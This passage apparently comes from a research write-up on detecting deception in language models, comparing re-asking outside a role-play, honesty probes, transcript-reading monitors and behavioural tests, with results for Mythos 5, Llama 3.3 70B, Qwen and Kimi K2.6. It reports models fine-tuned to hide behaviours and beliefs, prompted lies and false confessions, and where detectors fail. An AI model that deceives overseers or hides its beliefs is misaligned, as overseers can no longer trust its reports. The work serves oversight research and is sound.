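The simplest remedy is to ask again outside the frame. This works well when the model treats the role as a pretence, as with the secret service agent. It worked less well with Mythos 5, whose answers depended on how the question was worded. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Some models also give false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked models about hidden behaviours they had never been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two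 Qwen models.

Asking again in a new conversation removes the influence of the old one, as it did when separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence. That is enough to correct a falsehood, but not to tell whether the first answer was a lie, because the model may have believed something different in the earlier conversation.

Training probes on more varied frames is promising, but the benefit depends on what varies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses many differently worded instructions to be honest or dishonest. When Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on this data, its median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.81, slightly below the original probe's 0.84. It did better than the original on some models and worse on others. New wordings probably don't help much if the dishonest examples are still the ones that follow an instruction to be dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues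 avoided this problem by putting true and false answers after the same instruction. A natural next step would be to do the same with stories and long role-plays, and to include questions the user asks after the story or role-play has ended.

The evidence best supports combining probes with other tests, because the methods fail on different cases. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to lie, a language model reading the transcript detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe reached 0.84. On Kimi K2.6, the transcript reader scored 0.98 and the probe again scored 0.84. The transcript reader also outperformed the other methods on models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour, scoring 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

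A behavioural test can sometimes reveal a model's belief without a direct question. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to think that the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model chose the feminine form, "je suis allée". Sturgeon and colleagues' downstream reasoning test could do the same after a role-play with Darwin, as long as the user had clearly ended it.
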